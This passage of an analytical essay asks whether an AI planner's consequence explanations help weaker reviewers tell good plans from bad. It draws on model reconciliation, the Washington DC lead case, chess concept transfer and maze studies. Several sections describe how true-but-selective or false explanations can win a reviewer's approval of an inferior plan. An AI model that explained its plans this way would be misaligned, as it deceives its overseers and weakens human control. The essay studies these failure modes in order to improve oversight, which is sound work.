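# Do a planner's explanations of predicted consequences help weaker reviewers judge its plans?

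## What must the planner explain, and what counts as help?

An AI planner is a system that proposes a course of action towards a goal, such as a set of changes to a company's software or a schedule for running a treatment plant. A reviewer, which may be a person or another AI system, approves or rejects the plan before anyone carries it out. The reviewer may well be weaker than the planner, meaning worse at predicting the results of actions. A planner's or reviewer's world model is whatever it uses to make such predictions, such as a simulator, patterns learned in training or long experience of a trade.

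A reviewer who cannot foresee a plan's effects has little basis for approving it. One proposed remedy is for the planner to attach a consequence explanation to each plan, stating the effects it expects, what will cause them, and how uncertain it is. The explanation is meant to give the reviewer enough of the planner's knowledge to approve good plans and reject bad ones. Testing whether it does requires a definition of "help" that excludes explanations that merely persuade.

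### Proposing, evaluating and choosing

Eric Drexler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed an arrangement of this kind in *The Open Agency Model*. Generative models receive a goal as a prompt and produce many different plans. Separate AI systems compare and criticise the plans, and people use those evaluations to choose one. Other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while monitors watch for results that call for a revision. Drexler was arguing against a picture of advanced AI as a single agent that holds its own goals and forms plans internally, so that people see its plans only when it acts on them. He had large jobs in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug, and conceded that a single agent does well enough at driving a car or playing a board game.

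A plan in this arrangement has to exist in a form that the systems downstream can execute and that people can, with caveats, read. Drexler adds in a footnote that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection". This rule makes sense because plans are easy to generate and most go unused anyway, so rejecting a good plan for its bad explanation is a small loss. But the rule gives no reason to approve a plan that is clearly explained, and a planner selected for clear explanations could get better at explaining without getting any better at planning.

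Drexler stresses that arbitrarily capable AI systems could fill any of the roles in his model. An AI critic could therefore be as capable as the planner, but the person who makes the choice usually won't be.

In the Singapore Consensus, a statement of safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) advise developers to help reviewers understand the planning logic, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning of AI agents already in use. This is close to a consequence explanation, but most of it concerns how the agent arrived at its plan rather than what will happen if somebody carries the plan out. A reviewer can follow every step of a plan and still not know how it will affect things the steps never mention.

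### How a reviewer can be weaker

A reviewer can have fewer facts than the planner, weaker reasoning or less time, and the remedies differ. A reviewer who doesn't know a fact, such as that the pipes under an old street are made of lead, may reason well once they have it. Model reconciliation suits this case because it explains a plan by telling the reviewer which facts in their own model to change. Another reviewer may have all the relevant facts but fail to draw the conclusion, because the chain of inference is long or the field is unfamiliar. More facts won't help that reviewer much. The planner has to lay out the reasoning in steps small enough for the reviewer to judge; otherwise the reviewer is still taking the conclusion on trust.

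Lack of time is already a practical problem. Bengio and colleagues point out that people cannot approve every action of an agent that takes many in sequence. They also report that Anthropic and Perplexity both regard approval fatigue, where users get used to confirmation prompts and start approving them without scrutiny, as a core vulnerability. An explanation adds reading to every approval, so a reviewer who is short of time may do better with a brief explanation than with the full account that would help a reviewer who is short of facts.

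### Effects, causes and uncertainties

The three parts of a consequence explanation are easier to tell apart in a decision whose results are now known. This example involved no AI and concerns tap water in Washington, D.C. Three bodies share responsibility for that water, according to *District of Columbia's Drinking Water* (2005), a review by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress. The Army Corps of Engineers' Washington Aqueduct treats the water, and the District's Water and Sewer Authority (WASA) buys it and delivers it to homes. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) oversees both bodies.

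On 1 November 2000 the Aqueduct replaced free chlorine with chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia, as the disinfectant that stays in the water on its way to the tap. Chlorine reacts with natural matter in the water to form by-products that may cause cancer, and new federal limits on them were coming. EPA's *Changes in Lead Levels during Annual Switch to Free Chlorine* estimates that the switch to chloramine reduced these by-products by an average of 47%.

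Lead in the tap water rose. Utilities have to act when more than a tenth of the taps they sample exceed 15 parts per billion (ppb). In *Written Testimony of Donald S. Welsh*, Welsh (2004) told Congress that the worst tenth of sampled taps exceeded 75 ppb in the year to June 2002, 40 ppb in the first half of 2003, and 63 ppb in the second. Marc Edwards, an environmental engineer interviewed in *Out of Plumb* (Renner, 2009), estimated that the contamination affected at least many hundreds of children.

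EPA's *Elevated Lead in D.C. Drinking Water* (2007) traces the lead to the city's lead service lines. Years of high chlorine had probably coated the inside of these pipes with lead dioxide, which hardly dissolves. Chloramine lowered the water's oxidising strength, and the coating probably turned into other lead compounds that dissolve more easily, particularly when the water's pH is low and unsteady. EPA blamed the combination of lead pipes, past chlorine levels, pH and the switch to chloramine, and noted that other cities with lead plumbing would not necessarily see the same result. But when the Aqueduct went back to chlorine for five weeks in spring 2004, lead at two closely monitored homes fell by as much as a factor of ten, so it is hard to argue that the switch played no part.

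Suppose the Aqueduct had explained only the intended effect to a reviewer, which was that by-products would fall and the city would meet the new limits because chloramine forms fewer by-products than chlorine. This explanation would have been true, and the reviewer could have checked it, because EPA's *Microbial and Disinfection Byproduct Rules Simultaneous Compliance Guidance Manual* (1999) already listed a utility where the same change had reduced several groups of by-products. The plan would have passed Drexler's test for clarity, even though the reviewer would have learned nothing about lead.

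Each part of the explanation was missing something different. The effects left out an unwanted result in a part of the system that the plan was not about. Stating causes can help reviewers find such omissions. If the planner says that by-products will fall (an effect) because chloramine reacts less readily than chlorine (a cause), a reviewer who knows some chemistry can use that cause to work out effects in places the planner never looked, such as the inside of a lead pipe. For uncertainty, it might have been enough to say that the effect on the city's lead pipes was unknown.

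The Aqueduct's general manager, Thomas Jacobus, told The Washington Times (2004) that if chloramine had caused the lead problem, "we didn't know it at the time". A WASA spokesman gave much the same account to Adler (2004), in *Lead*. A planner cannot explain what its world model lacks, and few people seem to have considered this particular mechanism, since EPA's lead rule assumed that the more soluble kind of coating lines the pipes. But EPA had published a warning about the general risk in 1999, saying that changing the disinfectant can alter the water's redox potential (its tendency to oxidise what it touches) and with it the corrosion of lead. The agency recommended that utilities study the effect on lead before putting any new by-product control in place. An honest explanation from the Aqueduct in 2000 could hardly have predicted 75 ppb, but it could have included the warning and the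 recommended study, which might well have turned an approval into a request to test first.

The example also shows why weaker reviewers need more than facts. Adler reports that EPA approved the switch, even though it had published the warning itself. Someone had to connect a general statement in a long manual with a particular plan for a city full of lead pipes. (Renner notes that since late 2007, utilities have had to seek their oversight agency's approval for significant treatment changes.) For a move to chloramine, the same EPA manual also lists the growth of ammonia-eating bacteria, the return of coliform bacteria and weaker action against the parasite *Giardia*, which needs about 18 times as much exposure as it does with chlorine. If a planner had accurately listed all of these, with lead somewhere in the middle, the list might not have changed the decision.

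### Acceptance, overreliance and discrimination

Testing whether explanations help requires a reviewer to judge many plans, some good and some bad, with and without explanations, because one plan with a bad outcome is not enough evidence. Acceptance is how often the reviewer approves the planner's proposals, right or wrong. Overreliance is accepting the planner's output when it is wrong. Discrimination is how much more often the reviewer approves good plans than bad ones, or *G* − *B*, where *G* is the share of good plans approved and *B* is the share of bad plans approved. *B* also measures overreliance. Discrimination is zero for a reviewer who approves every plan, even though acceptance is then as high as possible, and it is also zero for a reviewer who rejects every plan.

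Take a constructed case. Without explanations, a reviewer approves 70% of good plans and 40% of bad ones. With explanations, the figures are 85% and 55%. Discrimination is 30 percentage points before and 30 after. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, counts good plans approved and bad plans rejected, so it also depends on *p*, the share of plans that are good:

accuracy = *p* × *G* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *B*)

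If 80% of plans are good, accuracy without explanations is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.60, or 68%. With explanations it is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.45, or 77%. Other mixtures of plans give other answers:

| Share of plans that are good | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Bad plans approved per 1,000 reviewed, without | Bad plans approved per 1,000 reviewed, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
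| 80% | 68% | 77% | 80 | 110 |
| 50% | 65% | 65% | 200 | 275 |
| 20% | 62% | 53% | 320 | 440 |

The pattern follows from the formula, because accuracy changes by *p* times the rise in *G*, minus (1 − *p*) times the rise in *B*. When both rise by the same 15 points, the change is 15 × (2*p* − 1) points, which is positive whenever more than half the plans are good. In that case, the same explanations given to the same reviewers will raise accuracy in a test with mostly good plans and lower it in a test with mostly bad ones. A user study that reports only accuracy therefore can't show whether its participants learned to tell good advice from bad or simply said yes more often.

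The nine-point gain in the first row is real, and it helps an organisation whose plans are mostly good, but it came from leniency. A reviewer who approved every plan unread would score 80% on that mixture, better than the 77% with explanations. An organisation that knows its plans are mostly good can just tell its reviewers to be more lenient. Organisations often don't know this, especially with a new planner or an unfamiliar kind of task.

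An approval also becomes weaker evidence that a plan is good. In the first row, 12.5% of approved plans are bad without explanations and 13.9% are bad with them, even though accuracy goes up. A rejection becomes stronger evidence that a plan is bad. Accuracy also counts both kinds of mistake equally, though one is often worse than the other. Holding up the chloramine plan for a study would have taken some time and money, while approving it without one exposed children to lead. If each good plan approved gains one unit and each bad plan approved loses five, the reviewer in the first row gains a net 160 units per 1,000 plans without explanations and 130 with them. In that row, explanations do net harm whenever approving a bad plan loses more than four times what approving a good one gains.

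So an explanation helps only if it widens the gap between approval of good plans and approval of bad ones, and even that is not always enough. If only a fifth of the plans are good, and an explanation raises approval of good plans by 20 percentage points and of bad plans by 10, the gap widens but accuracy falls by four points. The safest improvement is to reduce approval of bad plans without changing approval of good ones.

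The explanation of chloramine's intended effect fails this test because a utility in a city without lead pipes, where the same switch might well have been a good plan, could have given it word for word. It would have favoured approval equally in both cities. A sentence about what the switch might do to lead pipes would have mattered much more to a reviewer in Washington.

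## Can an explanation transfer part of a world model?

A warning about lead pipes would have added one fact to a reviewer's world model without changing the rest. In model reconciliation, the planner likewise passes on only those differences between its model and the reviewer's that affect how the plan looks to the reviewer. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues at Arizona State University formalized the idea mathematically in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), which called earlier methods a soliloquy because the planner justified its plan by its own model and ignored what the listener believed.

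### Plans, costs and updates

In this account, a model *M* consists of the facts at the start, the goal, and the available actions with their preconditions, effects and costs. A plan π is a sequence of actions. Its cost *C*(π, *M*) is the total cost of its actions if the plan reaches the goal in *M*, and infinite if it fails. The plan is optimal in *M* when *C*(π, *M*) = *L*(*M*), where *L*(*M*) is the lowest cost of any plan in *M*.

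Call the planner's model *P* and the reviewer's *R*. When a plan is optimal in *P* but not in *R*, the reviewer either sees a better alternative or doesn't see how the plan could work, so the planner has something to explain. A complete explanation *E* is a set of updates to the reviewer's model that meets these conditions:

- The plan is optimal for the planner, so *C*(π, *P*) = *L*(*P*).
- The plan is optimal for the reviewer after the updates, so *C*(π, *R* + *E*) = *L*(*R* + *E*).
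- Every update makes *R* agree with *P* on one more point.

The reviewer needs only enough of the planner's model that no alternative plan looks better. One of the group's examples is Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Somebody who doesn't know this will see the tucking as a wasted step. Learning one fact, that moving requires a tucked arm, is enough to make the robot's plan the best one they can think of.

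Strictly speaking, *R* is the reviewer's picture of the planner's model, including the planner's goals and costs. An update could therefore be "my goal is the shortest route, however dangerous". The reviewer would then understand why the plan is optimal for the planner but still have good reason to reject it. The examples below assume that planner and reviewer want the same thing.

### Four ways to explain a detour

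Suppose a rescue robot has to reach a room in a damaged building, and its supervisor outside has an old map. (The costs are invented.)

| Route | Supervisor's map | Robot's map |
|---|---|---|
| North, cost 6 | Door locked, far end clear | Door unlocked, far end collapsed |
| East, cost 9 | Clear | Blocked |
| South | Clear, cost 13 | Clear, cost 12 |

The supervisor expects the robot to go east, but the robot proposes to go south, the only way through. Their maps differ on four points. Chakraborti and colleagues define kinds of explanation that differ in how many of those points the robot mentions.

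A model patch explanation lists every difference. A plan patch explanation lists only the differences that concern actions in the plan, here the cost of the south route. That isn't enough to justify the plan, because the east route still appears to have a lower cost.

A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of updates that makes the plan optimal for the reviewer. Here, the robot only has to say that the east route is blocked, because the supervisor already believes that nobody can get through the north door. But the door is actually unlocked, and if the supervisor later learns this, the north route will seem available at a cost of 6 and the robot's plan will look wrong again. A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest set of updates that keeps the plan optimal for the reviewer whatever else they learn from the planner's model, so the robot must also say that the far end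 of the north route has collapsed.

| Explanation | What the robot states | Best route on the updated map | Could another true fact upset it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | South costs 12 | East, at 9 | It hasn't justified the plan |
| Minimally complete | East is blocked | South, at 13 | Yes, the unlocked north door |
| Minimally monotonic | East is blocked, north has collapsed | South, at 13 | No |
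| Model patch | All four differences | South, at 12 | No facts are left |

A program can find a minimally complete explanation by starting from the reviewer's model, trying updates one at a time and then in combination, and stopping at the smallest set that makes the plan optimal. For a monotonic explanation, it starts from the planner's model and looks for the largest set of differences that can safely go unmentioned. How much an explanation can leave out depends on the problem. In a block-stacking puzzle with ten differences between the models, minimally complete explanations needed two or three updates and monotonic ones three to five. In a delivery problem with five differences, both kinds needed four or five, so they could leave out at most one. The search is slow because the program must solve a new planning problem for each set it tries, and ten differences allow 1,024 sets. On the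 researchers' 2017 hardware, finding a minimally complete explanation for the block puzzles took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten.

The account assumes that the planner knows the reviewer's model, that the planner's updates are true, and that the reviewer reasons as well as the planner. Even when all three assumptions hold, a reviewer can approve a poor plan.

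### True statements that mislead

The definition requires the plan to be the planner's best, but a reviewer usually can't check that it is. Suppose a planner proposes an inferior plan and defends it with nothing but the truth:

| Route | Reviewer's map | Actual state | Reviewer's map after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | Blocked | Open, cost 8 | Blocked |
| Route 2 | Open, cost 10 | Blocked | Blocked |
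| Route 3 | Open, cost 14 | Open, cost 14 | Open, cost 14 |

The planner proposes route 3 and says only that route 2 is blocked. Route 3 is now the only open route on the reviewer's map, so the reviewer approves a journey costing 14 when one costing 8 was available. The reviewer's map is more accurate than before, with one route wrong instead of two. Without the explanation, the reviewer would have rejected route 3 for a bad reason, preferring route 2, which is impassable. But the rejection would have been correct, and it might have led the planner to search again.

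Suppose a second building is identical except that route 1 really is blocked. Route 3 is then the best plan, and "route 2 is blocked" is its minimally complete explanation. The reviewer has the same map and hears the same sentence in both buildings, so it gives the same answer. It rejects both the good plan and the bad one without the explanation, and approves both with it. The explanation raises acceptance from zero to 100%, but discrimination stays at zero, even though the explanation is true and the reviewer reasons perfectly.

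Monotonic explanations offer some protection. They must still hold whatever else the reviewer learns from the planner's model. A reviewer who learned everything in it would have the same model as the planner, so a plan that isn't optimal in the planner's model has no monotonic explanation. In the example, the reviewer would withdraw approval on learning that route 1 is open. But a reviewer who receives two or three updates can't tell whether the explanation is monotonic, because that depends on what the planner left out. A separate program could check, if the planner has an explicit model for the program to read. A rescue robot's map might qualify, but the patterns a language model has learned in training are much harder to inspect this way.

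Asking questions helps less than one might hope. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book by Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) on their group's research, describes a version in which the reviewer names the plans they expected and the planner explains only why its own plan is better than those. This makes explanations shorter and more relevant. But a reviewer who believes that route 1 is blocked won't name it. Asking whether any route is cheaper than the proposed one would be better, because an honest planner couldn't answer without mentioning route 1. Sreedharan and his colleagues concede that minimal explanations can amount to lies by omission, since they may rely on the reviewer's false beliefs to stay short.

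### Updates that are false

Chakraborti and colleagues noted in 2017 that they had chosen to require the updates to be true. Without that requirement, the same kind of search can produce explanations that the planner knows are false. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) illustrates this with a rescuer who takes a long route because rubble blocks the direct one in several places. A teammate with the original blueprint asks why. An honest answer has to mention every heap of rubble, because one heap alone doesn't explain the detour. A false claim that a certain door is blocked would be enough to explain it.

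They asked 147 people recruited online about this "white lie" and some related scenarios. Some participants imagined a human teammate, some a robot teammate, and others judged a robot's behaviour towards a human. About 60% of those with a robot teammate thought it fine to give the robot the false explanation. When the scenario added that the teammate would probably find out, fewer people supported the lie, except among those with a robot teammate. The survey measured opinions of such lies and didn't test whether anyone would notice one. Nothing in the formal account suggests that they would, since an optimal plan in a falsely updated model looks the same as an optimal plan in a truly updated one.

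Sreedharan and colleagues observe that lying takes more computation, because a planner that isn't bound by the truth has many more possible updates to search. This is somewhat reassuring, but in the rescue scenario the lie was shorter than the true explanation. A developer who rewarded the planner for brief explanations that satisfy reviewers would, in that scenario, be rewarding it for lying. A language model's stated reason may also not match whatever produced the plan, even when nobody intended to deceive.

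### Guessing what the reviewer believes

In practice *R* is in the reviewer's head, so the planner can't be sure what it contains. Sreedharan and colleagues let the planner mark the points it is unsure about. Four uncertain points give 16 possible versions of *R*, and the planner can look for one explanation that works for all of them. The same method works when several people with different knowledge have to approve a plan. But some reviewers will then hear things they already know, which Sreedharan and colleagues think may annoy them and reduce their trust. The planner can avoid this by first asking reviewers what they know. If the supervisor already knows that a certain path has collapsed, the robot may have nothing left to explain.

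Ho and Tran (2022), in *On Model Reconciliation*, go further and let the planner start with no knowledge of the reviewer's model. The planner and reviewer exchange proposals and objections until they agree. In one example, block *a* sits on block *b*, and the goal is to have *b* on *a*. The planner proposes four steps: lift *a* off *b*, put it down, pick up *b* and place it on *a*. The human reviewer, who doesn't know that you have to be holding a block before you can stack it, replies that one step is enough. After the planner corrects her, she suggests two steps, and the planner explains that she can't pick up a block with another on top of it. She then accepts the four-step plan.

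At that point she is still wrong about what unstacking a block requires, and neither she nor the planner can notice, because the error makes no difference to this plan. In Ho and Tran's next example, a puzzle where the error does make a difference, the planner finds it. So agreement on a plan is weak evidence that the reviewer now has the planner's world model. Even after a reviewer has agreed with the planner on fifty routine plans, an organisation can't assume that the reviewer can judge an unusual one.

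Another approach does not use the reviewer's model. Developers collect data on which pieces of information make a plan seem sensible to people, train a system to predict this, and have the planner send whatever the system recommends. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) warn in their survey of the field, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, that such explanations "may no longer be true" and may just be whatever users find satisfying. Even if developers restrict the system to true messages, they are still training it to raise acceptance. The planner in the three-route example could have learned to mention route 2 and leave out route 1 because this made reviewers more likely to accept its plan.

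### Reviewers who reason less well

The assumption of equal reasoning is the hardest to accept here, because the explanations are meant to help reviewers who are weaker than the planner. A person can have every relevant fact and still not see that a plan is the best one, just as a chess player can see the whole board and miss the winning move. The 2020 survey uses the term inference reconciliation for explanations that help people draw such conclusions.

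Some of these explanations answer questions about single steps. If a supervisor asks why the Fetch robot tucks in its arm, the planner can trace a causal chain from that step to the goal. Tucking the arm lets the robot move, and moving gets the block to its destination. If the supervisor asks why the plan leaves out some action, the planner can construct a plan that includes it and show that this plan has a higher plan cost. As Sreedharan and colleagues note, a single example doesn't establish that every plan with that action is worse. The planner may well have picked the best such plan, but the reviewer has to trust that it did.

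A more ambitious method is abstraction, in which the planner removes facts from the model until what remains is simple enough for the reviewer to reason about. To explain why the robot can't go north, for instance, the planner can drop the doors, the battery and the positions of other rescuers, and keep only which corridors are passable. Removing facts this way can remove obstacles but never adds any, so a plan that fails in the simplified model also fails in the full one. The reviewer can therefore see why an alternative is impossible without understanding the full model, and the conclusion is sound as long as the remaining facts are true.

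A plan that works in the simplified model can still fail in the full one if the planner has removed the obstacle that stops it. For example, the switch to chloramine would work in a description of Washington's water supply that left out the pipes. Abstraction is therefore a good way to rule out alternatives but a poor basis for approving the plan itself. It is also hard to know how much simplification a given person needs. Sreedharan and colleagues write that researchers are still far from an accurate model of the limits of human reasoning.

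### Testing the explanations on people

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study*, tested their explanations on people in a simulated search and rescue. They first tested whether people naturally explain plans this way. Participants took the robot's role, saw its map and a teammate's outdated one, and explained 12 plans by marking corrections on the teammate's map. The researchers excluded five people who had misunderstood the instructions, leaving 22. Twelve of these only had to show that each plan was correct and optimal, and mostly corrected every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and mostly gave minimally complete explanations.

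So the definitions fit what people do, at least on small maps. The participants were more confident that corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written notes, and some compared the plan with specific alternatives or worked out the costs, which the formal explanations leave to the listener.

In a second study, 27 people played the supervisor. On each of 12 maps, the robot proposed a route, and the participant had to say whether it was optimal or only workable. They could also pass, or ask for an explanation, which lost them 5 points. A correct answer earned 50 points and a wrong one lost 20. The researchers warned that approving an impassable route would lose 400 points, although no route was impassable. Those who asked for an explanation received a model patch, a plan patch or a minimally complete explanation at random. The great majority then answered correctly,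 and most participants agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand.

This is decent evidence that people can take in corrections to a map and reason from them, but not much evidence that they can tell good plans from bad ones. After a model patch or a minimally complete explanation, the researchers always counted "optimal" as the correct answer, so a participant who believed the robot every time would have had a perfect score on those maps. Only the plan patches required any caution, because on four or five maps (the paper gives both figures) they showed that the route would work but not that it was the best. Participants mostly answered correctly there too, so they weren't approving everything. But they were noticing that an explanation didn't prove enough, since every explanation was true and none made a bad route look good.

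Some other routes in the study are closer to what a reviewer has to worry about. In some cases, the robot could propose the route that was best on the participant's outdated map. It gave no explanation for these routes because none seemed necessary. The researchers meant the robot to do what people expected and save them the trouble of asking. These routes had an average cost of 16 on the robot's own map, compared with 5.5 for its optimal routes, though the comparison is rough because the averages come from different sets of cases. Participants asked for an explanation only about a third of the time when they saw one of these higher-cost routes, because it matched their outdated map. They asked considerably more often when they saw an optimal one.

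By the end of the study, most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. That was reasonable after 12 maps without a false statement or an impassable route. But they might have developed similar trust in a robot that occasionally misled them, before anyone found out.

### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

In these map studies, the supervisor lacked facts but could reason well enough once they had them. In chess, by contrast, both players see the whole board and know all the rules, but the stronger player better understands what will follow from a move. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, is stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract some of AlphaZero's understanding and teach it to people.

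AlphaZero's neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a set of weights on these numbers, which gives every position a score for how strongly the concept is present. They used convex optimisation to find weights that gave higher scores to the lines of play AlphaZero chose than to those it had considered and rejected. They didn't have to specify the concept in advance. The method produces a large number of candidate concepts, many of which are either familiar to human players or too obscure to be useful.

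The researchers therefore filtered the candidates. To test for novelty, they compared the network's representations of AlphaZero's games with its representations of human games, and kept the concepts that AlphaZero's games accounted for better than the human games did. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and checked whether it then chose better moves in other positions where the concept mattered.

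They taught four grandmasters the concepts that survived. Each grandmaster first tried to find the best continuation in positions that exemplified the concepts, then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better after the teaching than before. The lessons contained no verbal explanation, so the grandmasters had to work out for themselves what the examples had in common.

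This is the best reason to think that a planner can pass on some of its judgement as well as its facts. The grandmasters were already among the strongest players in the world, yet they learned something new that they could use in positions they hadn't seen. But the experiment had only four participants and simply compared their performance before and after, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with unusual puzzles. It also deliberately excluded concepts that a weaker player couldn't learn from examples, so it doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's strength lies in those concepts.

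A study of another chess program suggests that much of what a planner knows could be ideas people have no name for. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for familiar ideas such as control of the centre inside a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect these ideas with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength. Ideas that people don't yet have a name for may still be teachable, as the grandmasters showed, but a planner can't explain them just by choosing the right words.

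Judging a whole plan also takes much more than learning a concept. The grandmasters worked on positions that the researchers had selected because a particular concept mattered in them. A reviewer has to notice which concepts apply and weigh them against everything else in the plan. A grandmaster who has learned to value a quiet regrouping will see the attraction of a plan built around it, but the plan may still lose to a tactical reply three moves later that is unrelated to the concept. The new knowledge could then make a bad plan more appealing.

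The scoring did not rule out this possibility, because AlphaZero's continuation counted as the right answer and the grandmasters never had to reject a bad suggestion. A test of reviewing would mix AlphaZero's moves with tempting mistakes that display the same concept, and count how many of each the grandmasters approved before and after they were taught the concept.

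## When does an explanation reveal whether a plan is good?

The rescue robot could truthfully say "route 2 is blocked" in both buildings, whether or not its plan was the best one, so a supervisor who hears it learns nothing about which building the robot is in. An explanation is evidence that a plan is good only if it accompanies good plans more often than bad ones. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for calculating how much new evidence should change a probability.

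### Being convinced and running a check

Suppose that 70% of a planner's proposals are good, so the odds that a given plan is good are 7 to 3. (The figures here are invented.) In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is:

odds afterwards = odds before × (share of good plans with the explanation ÷ share of bad plans with it)

Suppose the planner can find a convincing explanation for 90% of its good plans and 80% of its bad ones. The ratio is 1.125, so a convincing explanation raises the odds that a plan is good from 2.33 to 2.63, and the probability from 70% to 72%. Now suppose the reviewer instead runs a check that 95% of good plans and 40% of bad plans pass. The ratio is 2.375, so a pass raises the probability from 70% to 85%.

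| What the reviewer learns | Probability that the plan is good |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 70% |
| The explanation is convincing | 72% |
| The explanation is unconvincing | 54% |
| The plan passes the check | 85% |
| The plan fails the check | 16% |

This check lets through two in five bad plans. But a reviewer who approves every plan that passes it has a discrimination of 55 percentage points, compared with 10 for one who approves every plan that convinces them.

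A convinced reviewer will probably feel much more than 72% sure, because they can see the explanation but not how often the planner would have found an equally convincing one for a bad plan. That frequency can also rise as planners improve. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well raters can tell a language model's right answers from its wrong ones after reading its justifications. Most of the raters were other language models, standing in for users. The measure gives wrong answers as much weight as right ones, so a rater can't score well by always agreeing with a model that is usually right.

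They followed one small model, Tulu3.1-8B, through its training on school mathematics. Before the model was trained towards the answers people prefer, raters who read its justifications caught 72% of the wrong answers that had fooled them without any justification. Afterwards they caught 60%. Across seven models, the justifications of the more accurate ones tended to be harder to judge, mainly when the answer was wrong. This may be partly because stronger models get only the harder questions wrong. Either way, a reviewer may find a better planner's remaining mistakes hard to spot.

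### Claims that a reviewer can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI states that a maze has a way out. To confirm this, a person has to solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person only has to trace it and check that it never crosses a wall. Computer science has many problems like this, where finding a solution takes a very long time but checking one is quick.

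Fok and Weld compared 29 published tests of AI explanations. The explanation let people check the AI's answer in only five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Three other tests had the same outcome, but in those, showing people the AI's answer and stated confidence worked as well without an explanation. Most of the remaining explanations listed the features that had influenced the AI, such as words in a review, which describes how the AI decided but doesn't establish that it was right. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the studies' results when they sorted them, and deciding which explanations are checkable is partly a matter of judgement.

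The check works whatever the planner's motives. A path that reaches the exit does so even if the AI didn't find it the way it says it did. But Fok and Weld note that maze paths allow only one-sided checking. If a path runs through a wall, it is a bad path, but there may still be a good one, and spotting the bad path doesn't help the reviewer find it. In their example, two people can always tell whether an AI is right, but it is right only 10% of the time. With the AI, the person who is 80% accurate alone reaches 82%, and the person who is 50% accurate alone reaches 55%. Similarly, a reviewer who can't plan gains from rejecting a plan only if the planner can produce a better one or doing nothing is acceptable.

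Plans are harder to check than mazes because much of the explanation is about the future. A checkable claim is one that the reviewer can test more cheaply than by redoing the planning. The switch to chloramine in Washington could have come with claims of several kinds:

| Claim | Example | Check before acting | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A present fact | The city has many lead service lines | Look at records, dig up a few pipes | Whether the fact matters |
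| A past result elsewhere | By-products fell at another utility | Read the published account | Whether this city is similar |
| An effect that a trial can show | Chloramine won't dissolve the coating in old pipes | Run treated water through a few of them | Effects too slow or rare for the trial |
| No serious side effects | Nothing else in the system will get worse | Look for a counterexample | Whatever the search missed |
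| No better plan exists | Other treatments would cost more or do less | Compare the alternatives on the list | Alternatives that aren't on the list |
| A probability | There is a 10% chance that lead will exceed the limit | None, for a single plan | Whether the planner's 10% can be trusted |

The checks get weaker towards the bottom of the table, where the claims matter most to the decision. Fok and Weld expect the same difficulty in mazes. They conjecture that drawing the path to one exit wouldn't help people much in deciding which of three exits is nearest, but that drawing the shortest paths to all three would. Even then, someone has to check that each path is the shortest. Fok and Weld also warn that checking is limited when the outcome depends partly on chance, because no explanation makes the future fully predictable.

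A useful claim is one that a bad plan would probably fail, such as the claim about the pipe coating. Being checkable isn't enough, since the claim about by-products was easy to confirm but didn't help. If no useful claim can be tested before acting, the planner may still be able to offer one that would fail soon after the plan starts if the plan is bad. For example, it could predict the lead level at a few monitored homes after one district has used chloramine for a week, and the reviewer could approve only that week-long trial.

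### Mazes with easy and hard explanations

Whether people bother to check is a separate question, and the best-known experiments on it used mazes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023, first released in 2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tried to explain why earlier studies had found that explanations did not reduce overreliance and sometimes increased it. They suspected that checking those explanations took about as much effort as doing the task.

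In five studies, 731 people recruited online had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The mazes were 10 by 10 squares (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 (hard). A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right exactly 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, or read it as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right"). When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

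The table gives the estimated reductions in overreliance on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, where zero means no difference:

| Change | Mazes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| From no explanation to a highlighted path | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| From no explanation to a highlighted path | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| From no explanation to a highlighted path | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
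| From written directions to a highlighted path | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| From written directions to a highlighted path | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| From a 1-cent to a 50-cent bonus per correct maze | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

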